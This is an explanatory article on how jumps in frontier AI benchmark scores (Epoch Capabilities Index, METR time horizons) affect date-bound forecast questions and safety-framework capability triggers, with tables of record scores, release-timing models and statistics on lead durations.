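# Setting AI capability thresholds and deadlines when progress comes in jumps

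## What is a date-bound capability trigger?

A date-bound capability trigger is a rule that ties a level of AI ability to a date or period and attaches a consequence. One example is "If any model scores above 160 on this index by 31 December, the question resolves Yes." A looser example is "Test the newest model for dangerous abilities every six months." Forecasters write the first kind to find out what people expect of AI and, later, who was right. AI developers write the second kind into their safety frameworks, the published policies in which a company links levels of capability to the tests it will run and the safeguards it will put in place.

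A threshold is the capability level that matters when AI crosses it. In a safety framework, a trigger is the rule that requires a stated action once AI reaches a threshold, a date arrives, or progress hits a stated rate. In a forecast question, the equivalent is resolution, which is the decision, under the question's written rules, on how it came out. Either way, somebody has to measure what the best AI can do. The best measured score stays flat for weeks or months, then jumps when a company releases a better model.

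### Benchmarks and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare models. The score is usually the share of tasks solved. The frontier on such a measure is the best score any model has reached by a given date. A release that raises the frontier is a record, and the size of the increase is a jump. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on an index where the previous best was 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, which made it a record with a jump of 5.

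The frontier rises in steps, as a table of scores on the same index from the research organisation Epoch AI shows for December 2025 to April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 154.7 on 11 December 2025, and no model beat it for eight weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model, and the better of the two, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 155.9. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 157.9 four weeks later, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.3 seven weeks after that, on 23 April. In between, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro (155.1) and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 (156.3), but neither moved the frontier. The three steps were about 1.1, 2.1 and 3.4 points high.

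### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index in those examples is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI built it because a single benchmark can only distinguish models within a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI points out that bad and terrible models both score 0% on a hard test, while good and superb models both score close to 100% on an easy one. Models improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle range, where scores distinguish them.

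Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method for joining many short rulers into a long one. They assign each model a single capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is then

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, a model four units better 98%, and a model five units better 99.3%. So one unit of capability adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve and about one point near the top, which is what people mean when they call a benchmark saturated.

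Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models need not have been scored on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were scored on. The fit settles only relative positions, because adding the same amount to every *C* and every *D* doesn't change the predictions. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, much as Celsius did with freezing and boiling water. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a score of 160 is above GPT-5 by half the distance between those two models. The scale has no maximum, and a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

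The ECI is awkward to base a rule on because old scores change. Epoch AI refits all the data together, so a model's score can shift a little when other models take new tests. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. In the later Epoch AI table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0. Whether the frontier first passed 160 in April or in June therefore depends on which fit is used. Lee reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but the score was 169 by the time Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it. In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed its statistical method to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, as Barry (2026) explained in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Bogaart and colleagues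 put the average shift at about one point for models stronger than GPT-4. The uncertainty is much larger, with a range of 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in the earlier table.

A single score also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary by field. In Lee's breakdown of the scores, GPT-6 Astra led the general index and set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. A rule about one dangerous skill may therefore need a narrower measure than the ECI.

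### METR's time horizon

The other measure that matters here comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length means the time a human expert needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. The researchers collected more than 800 timed human attempts, let each AI model try each task about eight times, and fitted a curve:

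probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months, possibly faster towards the end. The ECI shows a similar trend on a different scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

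A two-hour horizon is a rough measure of how difficult a task a model can complete, though people often take it to mean that the model can work on its own for two hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5's horizon as about two hours and 17 minutes. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

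Two measurement problems affect deadlines. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases, so a record-setting model may still be unmeasured when a deadline passes. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Users of Manifold, a prediction market site, have still traded on whether the horizon would exceed various numbers of hours in 2026, though METR may not be able to measure the higher numbers reliably before the year ends.

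### Four kinds of rule

The simplest case is a forecast question with a deadline. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. It copies a question from a yearly survey announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The rules cover some of the possible problems. If Epoch AI rescales the index, the year-end scores count, and the judge may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. If a company releases a model in December and Epoch AI scores it in January, the judge may count it. Traders bet on bands five points wide, with one band ending at 174.9 and the next starting at 175.0. With the top score at 174, a one-point revision, the average size of the November shift, could change the winning band without any new model.

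Forecast questions sometimes take their threshold from a company's own safety framework. In *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would, by the end of 2025, rate one of its systems "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk before safeguards. The answer to such a question depends on the company's judgement and when it announces its ratings, as well as on what the system can do.

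A calendar-based test schedule requires a check after a set number of months, whatever happens in between. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, required evaluations every three months. A year later, the company acknowledged that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing (Anthropic, 2026). Under the version in force since February 2026, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

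Other rules have no date and apply whenever a model crosses a threshold. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required stronger safeguards in place. If it could not put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk with interim measures. The timing of tests still matters under such rules, because a company learns that a model has crossed a threshold only when it tests the model.

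The last kind is a rate trigger, which fires when progress runs a stated multiple faster than some baseline. One threshold in Anthropic's framework concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify that it meant the pace of AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers, because readers had interpreted the text both ways. Calculating a rate requires measuring frontier capabilities at two points in time, and when progress comes in jumps, the choice of window between those points can change the result considerably.

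### The same slope, two answers

Suppose the frontier on some index stands at 149 on 1 January and gains 12 points a year, and the question is whether it will be above 160 by 31 December. If it rises steadily by one point a month, it passes 160 at the start of December and the answer is Yes. Suppose instead that it rises at the same average pace, but in jumps of 4 points every four months. If the jumps come on 1 May, 1 September and 1 January, the frontier is still at 157 on 31 December, so the answer is No, even though it reaches 161 a day later. If each jump came two months earlier, the frontier would reach 161 on 1 November, and the answer would be Yes a month sooner than with steady growth.

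| Date | Smooth line | Steps on 1 May, 1 September, 1 January | Steps on 1 March, 1 July, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| 1 September | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| 1 November | 159 | 157 | 161 |
| 1 December | 160 | 157 | 161 |
| 31 December | just under 161 | 157 | 161 |
| **Above 160 by 31 December?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

A forecaster could have the yearly pace exactly right and still get the question wrong.

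The same thing happens with real scores. A straight line on the ECI from the record of 11 December 2025 (154.7) to the record of 23 April 2026 (161.3) crosses 160 in the last week of March, but the actual frontier on 31 March was 157.9. A question about reaching 160 would have resolved No with a deadline at the end of March and Yes with one at the end of April, at least on the scores in Epoch AI's later table. Real jumps also vary in size and spacing, so a serious forecast needs a probability model of both.

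When progress comes in jumps, a safety trigger can fire too early, for no reason, or too late. Using the first staircase in the table, suppose a company needs certain safeguards once a model passes 160, and they take three months to build. If work starts only when a model passes 160, it starts on 1 January, with a model at 161 already in use, and the safeguards arrive three months late. If work starts at 156 instead, it starts on 1 September and finishes a month before the safeguards are needed. But the September model might have been the last record for a year. The company would then have spent money and slowed its products for a danger that had not come, and after a few false alarms its staff might stop taking the trigger seriously. The lower threshold also doesn't always help, since a single jump from 153 to 161 would cross both thresholds on the same day.

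No choice of threshold and testing schedule can eliminate both false alarms and late warnings. Lower thresholds and more frequent tests give earlier warnings but also more false ones, and the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. For a forecast question, a misleading Yes is about as bad as a misleading No. For a rule about help with biological weapons, a late alarm could be far worse than an early one. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it conceded that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, accepting the downsides of acting early.

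## Why does AI progress reach the public in steps?

The best scores from public AI models can rise in steps for three reasons. Companies save up improvements and release them together. Researchers sometimes find a new method that raises capability quickly inside the lab. And some tests give no credit for partial success, so a steadily improving model scores almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly scores well. These causes call for different precautions, even though a chart of best scores can look the same for all three.

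### Companies save up improvements

A released model's abilities stay the same until the company puts out a new version, even if the company's research advances every week. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a study of how fast AI models lose revenue to newer ones, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) worked out when a company should release a model.

In this model, a firm's underlying capability grows smoothly at rate *g*. Each release costs a fixed amount *F* for evaluation, safety work and setting up the service. The firm therefore lets improvements build up until they reach an amount *D*, then releases them all at once.

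The size of *D* depends on how customers respond. Buyers compare models, so a slightly better model wins few customers and a clearly better one wins many, while a model that already has most of the market has few left to win. Zhang and colleagues estimated the strength of this effect from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. They estimate that if rivals did not improve, a firm with 5% of the market would have 17% after improving by half a standard deviation, 45% after one, 76% after one and a half, and 93% after two. One standard deviation is about a year of progress at the frontier.

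Call the extra yearly profit from releasing *G*(*D*). Each day the firm waits, it gives up a day of that profit, less the interest it saves by paying *F* later. In return, the model it finally releases is slightly better and earns slightly more on every later day. The firm releases when these balance, which happens at

*gG*′(*D*) = *r*[*G*(*D*) − *rF*],

where *r* is the interest rate and *G*′(*D*) is the extra profit from one more unit of improvement. Its releases then come every *D*/*g*. If *N* equally capable firms take turns, the public gets a new model about every *D*/(*Ng*).

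Suppose capability grows by 12 points a year on some index and *D* is 4 points. Each firm then releases a model every 4/12 of a year, or four months. If three firms take turns, a new model comes out about every 40 days and beats the previous firm's model by about 1.3 points. If all three released on the same day, the frontier would stay flat for four months and then jump by 4 points, even though research moved at the same pace. The same would happen if two of the firms were 5 points behind the leader, because their releases would never set a record.

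A higher release cost raises *D*. If safety testing makes each release more expensive, the model predicts fewer releases and bigger jumps, so requiring costly tests before every release could make the public frontier harder to predict.

The formula assumes that rivals don't change, but they plainly do. Zhang and colleagues also simulated two equal firms that decide every month whether to release. When a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each firm releases four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival and never in the same month. When a release costs 4% to 6%, each firm releases only once or twice a year. At costs between 1% and 3%, the simulation didn't settle into a stable pattern.

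Real releases seem to bunch together more than that. Anthropic was the leading developer on the marketplace, and its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. This figure is based on only eight models, but it suggests that companies respond to each other's launches, or at least that their releases aren't evenly spaced.

### New methods

The release model assumes that capability grows smoothly inside the lab. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on a similar assumption. It calls this "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. The assumption doesn't extend to calendar time, which matters a great deal for any rule with a date in it. If AI systems took over much of the research, effort could grow so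 fast that capability leapt ahead within weeks, and the assumption would still hold.

Shah and colleagues begin their case with other technologies. When thousands of people work on a problem, they split it into many smaller ones, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched history for sudden leaps and found several that each matched more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. But they had to search widely, and Shah and colleagues conclude that such leaps are rare.

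The evidence that AI improves predictably is strongest for broad measures. Owen (2024) found that scores averaged over many tasks were predictable to within 20 percentage points when training computation rose tenfold. Scores on single tasks jump more often, but seldom from the level of guessing to above 90%. Shah and colleagues found only a few such cases, including GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a task that its designers had chosen to trip up language models. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation, so smaller increases might have shown a gradual rise.

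This is good evidence against a leap from today's chatbots to a system that can do every job, but it is much less useful for setting deadlines. An error of 20 points is tolerable when judging whether AI is about to transform the economy, but far too large when predicting whether a model will pass 70% by December.

Shah and colleagues can also tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general, and they don't rule out a new training technique that far outperforms the old ones. The training behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is the obvious recent candidate. A jump can also happen without a new release. If someone outside the company finds a better way to prompt a model or connect it to tools, every user could gain abilities that the company never tested.

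The blogger thezvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, doesn't think continuity is a safe assumption. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like jumps from the outside, and AI that speeds up AI research could bring larger ones. A more serious objection is that even if ability grows smoothly, a model's behaviour can change abruptly once it becomes just good enough for a new strategy to work. Shah and colleagues agree that such threshold effects are the best argument against continuity, but reply that other technologies have thresholds too and rarely progress in leaps. That is a fair answer about how capability grows, but it doesn't address when a dangerous task becomes possible, which is what matters for a safety trigger.

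Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a more drastic jump, in which a new kind of AI, far more powerful and far cheaper to run, suddenly appears in an unprepared world. He argues that a fairly simple method for general intelligence remains undiscovered, and points to the human brain as proof that it exists. He concedes that profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier, but gives counterexamples such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase is a weak comparison for AI, where research spending runs to billions of dollars a year. One reader of the post commented that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, have matched it without doing much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that everything built on this approach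 might share the same limit.

DeepMind's data can't settle this dispute because they come from the current approach to AI, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink their plan if a different approach replaced it. Within a year or two, a jump is more likely to come from a new technique within the current approach than from a different approach. Such a technique is also enough to upset a forecast that depends on a few points.

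### All-or-nothing scoring

A score can jump even when neither the release schedule nor the research does. Suppose a task has *k* parts, a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if every part is right. If mistakes on different parts are independent, the model passes with probability *p*^*k*, as Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, set out. Here is what happens if each release improves *p* by the same 10 points:

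| Release | Each part right | All 3 parts right | All 10 parts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Second | 60% | 22% | 0.6% |
| Third | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| Fourth | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| Fifth | 90% | 73% | 35% |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that AI could barely do these tasks for three releases and then improved by 32 points over the next two. After the third release, they would confidently expect a question about passing 30% to resolve No, but it resolves Yes two releases later.

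In practice, a model's mistakes on different parts of a task are rarely independent, because whether it understands the task can affect its success on every part. The true score therefore usually falls between *p*^*k* and *p*, and the jump is milder than in the table.

A pass mark exaggerates small changes in the same way. In one of Alpay and Alakkad's examples, a model of size 9 is right 89% of the time and a model of size 10 is right 90%. With a pass mark of 90%, only the larger model passes. If the answer had ten independent parts that all had to be right, a model would need a size of about 95 to pass.

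Alpay and Alakkad also tested nine language models on 23 problems, six of which required two correct answers each. Eight models solved none of the six, and the ninth solved them all. They attribute this jump to the scoring, but it remains with partial credit. The eight weaker models then earned at most 1 point out of 6 and the ninth earned 6, so the best model was much better than the rest on these problems.

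The evidence that scoring often matters is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that most apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, involved multiple-choice questions or answers that had to match exactly. With more gradual scoring, progress looked smoother and was easier to predict. Shah and colleagues accept this but warn against taking too much comfort from it, because researchers may think of the smoother measure only after seeing the jump.

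The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters in practice. If a cyberattack has ten steps and fails when any one of them fails, a model that improves from 80% to 90% on each step improves from 11% to 35% on the whole attack, which is a real jump in danger for the victims. Scoring each step separately would have given testers warning of the jump, and running the whole attack many times might have too. A model with a 0.6% chance of success will probably fail all of ten attempts, but it should succeed about six times in a thousand.

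### When earlier tests help

Suppose a company needs safeguards in place before it releases a model that scores above 160, and its unreleased models improve by one point a month. The public sees a model at 157 and then, four months later, one at 161. If the company tests them every month, it also sees 158, 159 and 160, so it can estimate when it will cross the threshold and either have the safeguards ready by then or delay the release. An outside forecaster gets this warning only if the company publishes its results.

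Now suppose a new training method takes the company's best model from 157 to 165 between two monthly tests. Weekly tests would reveal the jump a few weeks sooner, but the company still could not have predicted it from earlier scores. The company can hold back the release, but safeguards against theft of the model or dangerous use inside the company need to be ready before the jump. To allow for jumps of 8 points, they would have to be in place by the time its best model reached 152. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that less predictable improvements require a wider safety margin, which at some point becomes too wide for any company to maintain.

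## How big are the steps, and do they cluster?

Between March 2023 and June 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 17 times. The average jump was 2.1 points and the average wait between records was 70 days, but few records came close to both averages. The jumps ranged from 0.3 to 6.6 points and the waits from 16 to 352 days.

### The record since GPT-4

The scores below are from a table Epoch AI compiled from its data of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI lists reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. Merging the two lists and dropping five models that led only among non-reasoning models leaves 18 models.

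| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Days since last record | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 352 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 40 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 34 | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 38 | 1.20 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 84 | 6.64 |
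| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 96 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 104 | 1.96 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 16 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 55 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 58 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 61 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 42 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 23 | 2.01 |
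| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 56 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 28 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 49 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 47 | 0.77 |

To compare how irregular the waits and the jumps are, we can divide the standard deviation of each by its average. We call the result the spread. For waits, the spread is 0 if they are all equal, about 1 if a record is equally likely on any day, and more than 1 if long pauses alternate with bursts of records.

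The waits have a spread of 1.10, mostly because of the 352-day wait after GPT-4. Without it, the average wait falls to 52 days and the spread to 0.48. If records arrived at random, fewer than one in fifty sets of 16 waits would be this regular. Records since early 2024 have therefore come more regularly than we would expect by chance, though a typical wait still differs from the average by more than three weeks.

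The jumps have a spread of 0.85. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, account for 35% of the rise since GPT-4. Without their two jumps, the spread is 0.59. The 5-point jump to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 would be the third largest in the table.

A long wait between releases is a poor guide to the size of the next jump. If companies save up improvements between releases, longer waits should bring bigger jumps. For the 16 waits since Claude 3 Opus, the correlation between wait length and jump size is 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but without o1-mini and o1 it is −0.16. The longest wait ended with a gain of only a third of a point.

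Many of the jumps are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives a 90% range for 15 of the 17 models that raised the frontier; the other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, fix the scale. The bottom of the new model's range is above the old record for only five models: o1-mini, o1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. This test is strict because some errors affect both models equally and cancel out in a comparison. A milder test, ignoring gains of less than one point, removes four records and raises the average wait since early 2024 from 52 to 62 days.

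Later revisions can be as large as a typical jump. They raised GPT-6 Astra's score by three points and Claude Fable 5.1's by two, from the 164 that Lee reported to the 166 that Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a weakness in the statistical method that Epoch AI adopted in November. The index's S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones, and the replacement value it chooses affects the results.

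The dates can also mislead, because Epoch AI dates each record by the model's release but needs at least four benchmark results before it can score the model. The post ProPakistani quoted about Claude Fable 5's record was from 16 June, a week after the release. A question that closed between those dates could have missed the record.

### How long models and companies stay in front

In July 2026 Epoch AI measured how long each leading AI model had held the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days and o1 for 98. Seventeen models had led since GPT-4, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counted any increase in the best score as a change of leader, however small the increase and whichever company made the model.

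In the September table, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that it had "changed hands 17 times", but in eight of those cases OpenAI beat its own record. OpenAI held the lead for 1,020 of the 1,183 days between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Since GPT-4's long run, a company has typically led for 78 days, with a range of 16 to 216. Whether a new model will take the lead by March is therefore quite a different question from whether a different company will.

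The September table also has 17 models after GPT-4, but not the same 17. GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in July but lower in September. The lead held by o1 lasted 98 days in the July study, which puts the next record on 25 March 2025, but 104 days by the September table, which dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March.

Averages of finished leads also leave out the current one. By the end of the September data, Claude Fable 5 had led for 84 days, longer than 13 of the 16 finished leads since GPT-4. GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.4 points of it in early July, and Claude Opus 5 came within 0.9 later that month. Long leads cover more days, so a lead in progress on any given day is more likely to be a long one, and leaving it out makes the typical lead look shorter than it is.

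The intervals are different for a company's own best score. To make release timing realistic in a simulation of the AI market, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, recorded each date on which one of eight leading developers beat its own previous best on any of 20 benchmarks. The average interval was 3.39 months, both for all eight developers and for the five that had led the field at some point since 2023. The median was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta. OpenAI's mean was much higher than its median, at 4.4 months, so it had many short intervals and a few very long ones.

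These figures probably make companies look a little faster than they are. Dave and colleagues had to drop any pairing of company and benchmark with fewer than two improvements, since there was no interval to measure, and those are often the slow cases. They also left out four benchmarks where scores changed too often to reflect major releases.

If three companies each improved every 3.4 months, evenly staggered, there would be an improvement about every 34 days. The frontier has actually moved every 52 days since early 2024, because an improvement counts only if it beats everyone else's best. In October 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, nine points above the Gemini model of early September. This was the largest gain of the season, but it didn't move the frontier because two models were already at 169, as Mantell and Stewart reported.

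### A faster trend since reasoning models

The pace of progress changed during the period the table covers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest curve is a single straight line, and another has separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The rest bend upwards, including one that goes to infinity at a finite date.

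A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI tested the curves on prediction. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far off the curve's predictions were for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. In the September version of the ECI, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and the others by 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the two lines are 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

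WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training works especially well. Someone setting a threshold for another skill, such as persuasion or laboratory work, can't assume that it sped up too.

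The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI looked for a single bend in the ECI in an earlier analysis and placed it in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. The pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. On METR's time horizon, the same analysis put the change in October 2024 and found a speed-up of only 40%. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data can't show whether the pace has settled at a new level or is still rising.

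Even a good trend line leaves wide uncertainty about how high the next record will be. Epoch AI extended its line for reasoning models to about 168 on 9 November 2026, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, at the top of the range, though the new statistical method makes the comparison inexact by a point or so. At the trend's pace, the 10-point range covers more than eight months of progress.

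### Stalled or due?

By 1 September 2026, no model had set a new record for 84 days. A forecaster might have concluded that a new record was due, because companies improve their best models every three or four months, or that the long pause was a sign that progress had stalled. Evidence supports both arguments, but they lead to opposite forecasts for a question that closes in October.

The strongest evidence for a stall comes from outside the ECI. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, from superconductors and protein structures to Formula 1 lap times. The AI portion covers 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. For each task, they marked the attempts that beat all earlier ones.

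In every case they studied, most records came in short bursts, separated by very long stretches in which nobody improved on the best result. The more attempts had failed since the last record, the more were likely to fail before the next.

Yin and Wang explain this with two kinds of attempt. A radical attempt starts from scratch, and it becomes less likely to beat the record as the record rises. An incremental attempt keeps the best existing solution and tries to improve one part of it. When that succeeds, people move on to the next part, where improvement may still be easy, so one record leads quickly to others. When the current part is already very good, nearly every attempt to improve it fails. In their model, if 20 attempts have failed since the last record, there is roughly an even chance that at least 20 more will fail.

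This is hard to apply to a deadline because Yin and Wang count attempts, not days. In the ECI table, o1 led for 104 days, during which companies released 12 other models that Epoch AI scored. Claude Fable 5 had led for only 84 days by September, but companies had already released about 20 others in that time. Companies also release more models every year, so the wait for a new record can grow in attempts while shrinking in days. It is also unclear what should count as an attempt, since many of the models released during those two leads were small or cheap and had no chance of setting a record.

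Yin and Wang's other results fit the ECI better. In programming contests where everyone could see the best solution, entrants set about 2.3 times as many records as when solutions were secret. When solutions were secret, the record holder kept setting records at a nearly steady rate while everyone else fell further behind. Leading AI companies mostly keep their methods secret, and OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records after GPT-4, eight of them by beating its own record. But OpenAI also releases many models, which may explain its lead as much as any advantage from holding the record.

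*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), which does use calendar time, seems at first to contradict the idea of bursts. It uses 1.74 million product records to follow the best available electronic components from year to year, and counts a gain of at least 26% over the previous best as a large advance. In 29 capabilities examined closely, 78% of the runs of large advances lasted only one year. On average, the first year brought 79% of the improvement made over three years.

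That doesn't rule out clustering. If each year had an independent 22% chance of a large advance, 78% of runs would last only one year anyway. Yearly data also can't show a burst of three records in one summer, the kind that matters for a deadline a few months away.

The ECI table allows a more direct test. If records become due, a lead should be more likely to end the longer it lasts. If pauses signal a stall, it should become less likely to end. Here is what happened to all 18 leads, including GPT-4's and the unfinished one of Claude Fable 5:

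| Days the lead had lasted | Leads that got this far | Ended within the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3 |
| 30 | 15 | 9 |
| 60 | 6 | 2 |
| 90 | 3 | 2 |

The last row leaves out Claude Fable 5 because the data stop at day 84 of its lead. If the chance of a new record were constant, about a third of the leads in each row would have ended within 30 days. Instead, only 3 of 18 ended in the first month and 9 of the remaining 15 in the second. A difference that large would be unusual by chance, and it favours the view that a new record becomes more likely the longer the current one has stood. This could happen without companies keeping to a schedule, because rivals may need a month or two to beat each new record.

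The forecaster of September 2026 needed help with leads that had passed 60 days, where the table is almost useless because only six leads got that far. Two of the six ended within the next month, two more ended in the month after that, GPT-4's went on for most of a year, and Claude Fable 5's had not ended.

Including GPT-4's lead also changes the result of a test closer to Yin and Wang's. The test compares, for each day in the record, how long the frontier had already been flat with how much longer it stayed flat. Since Claude 3 Opus, the correlation is about −0.4, so the longer a pause had lasted, the sooner the next record tended to come. With GPT-4's lead included, the correlation is about +0.1, so longer pauses tended to have slightly more waiting left. The negative correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because random arrivals tend to produce a somewhat negative correlation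 when there are only 16 waits and, by chance, none is very long.

Whether to include GPT-4 therefore depends on how much competition a forecaster expects in the future. In 2023 OpenAI was far ahead and had few serious rivals. A forecaster who expects several companies to stay close together has good reason to leave GPT-4 out. One who thinks a company might again find a method its rivals can't quickly copy should keep it in and allow for a very long pause.

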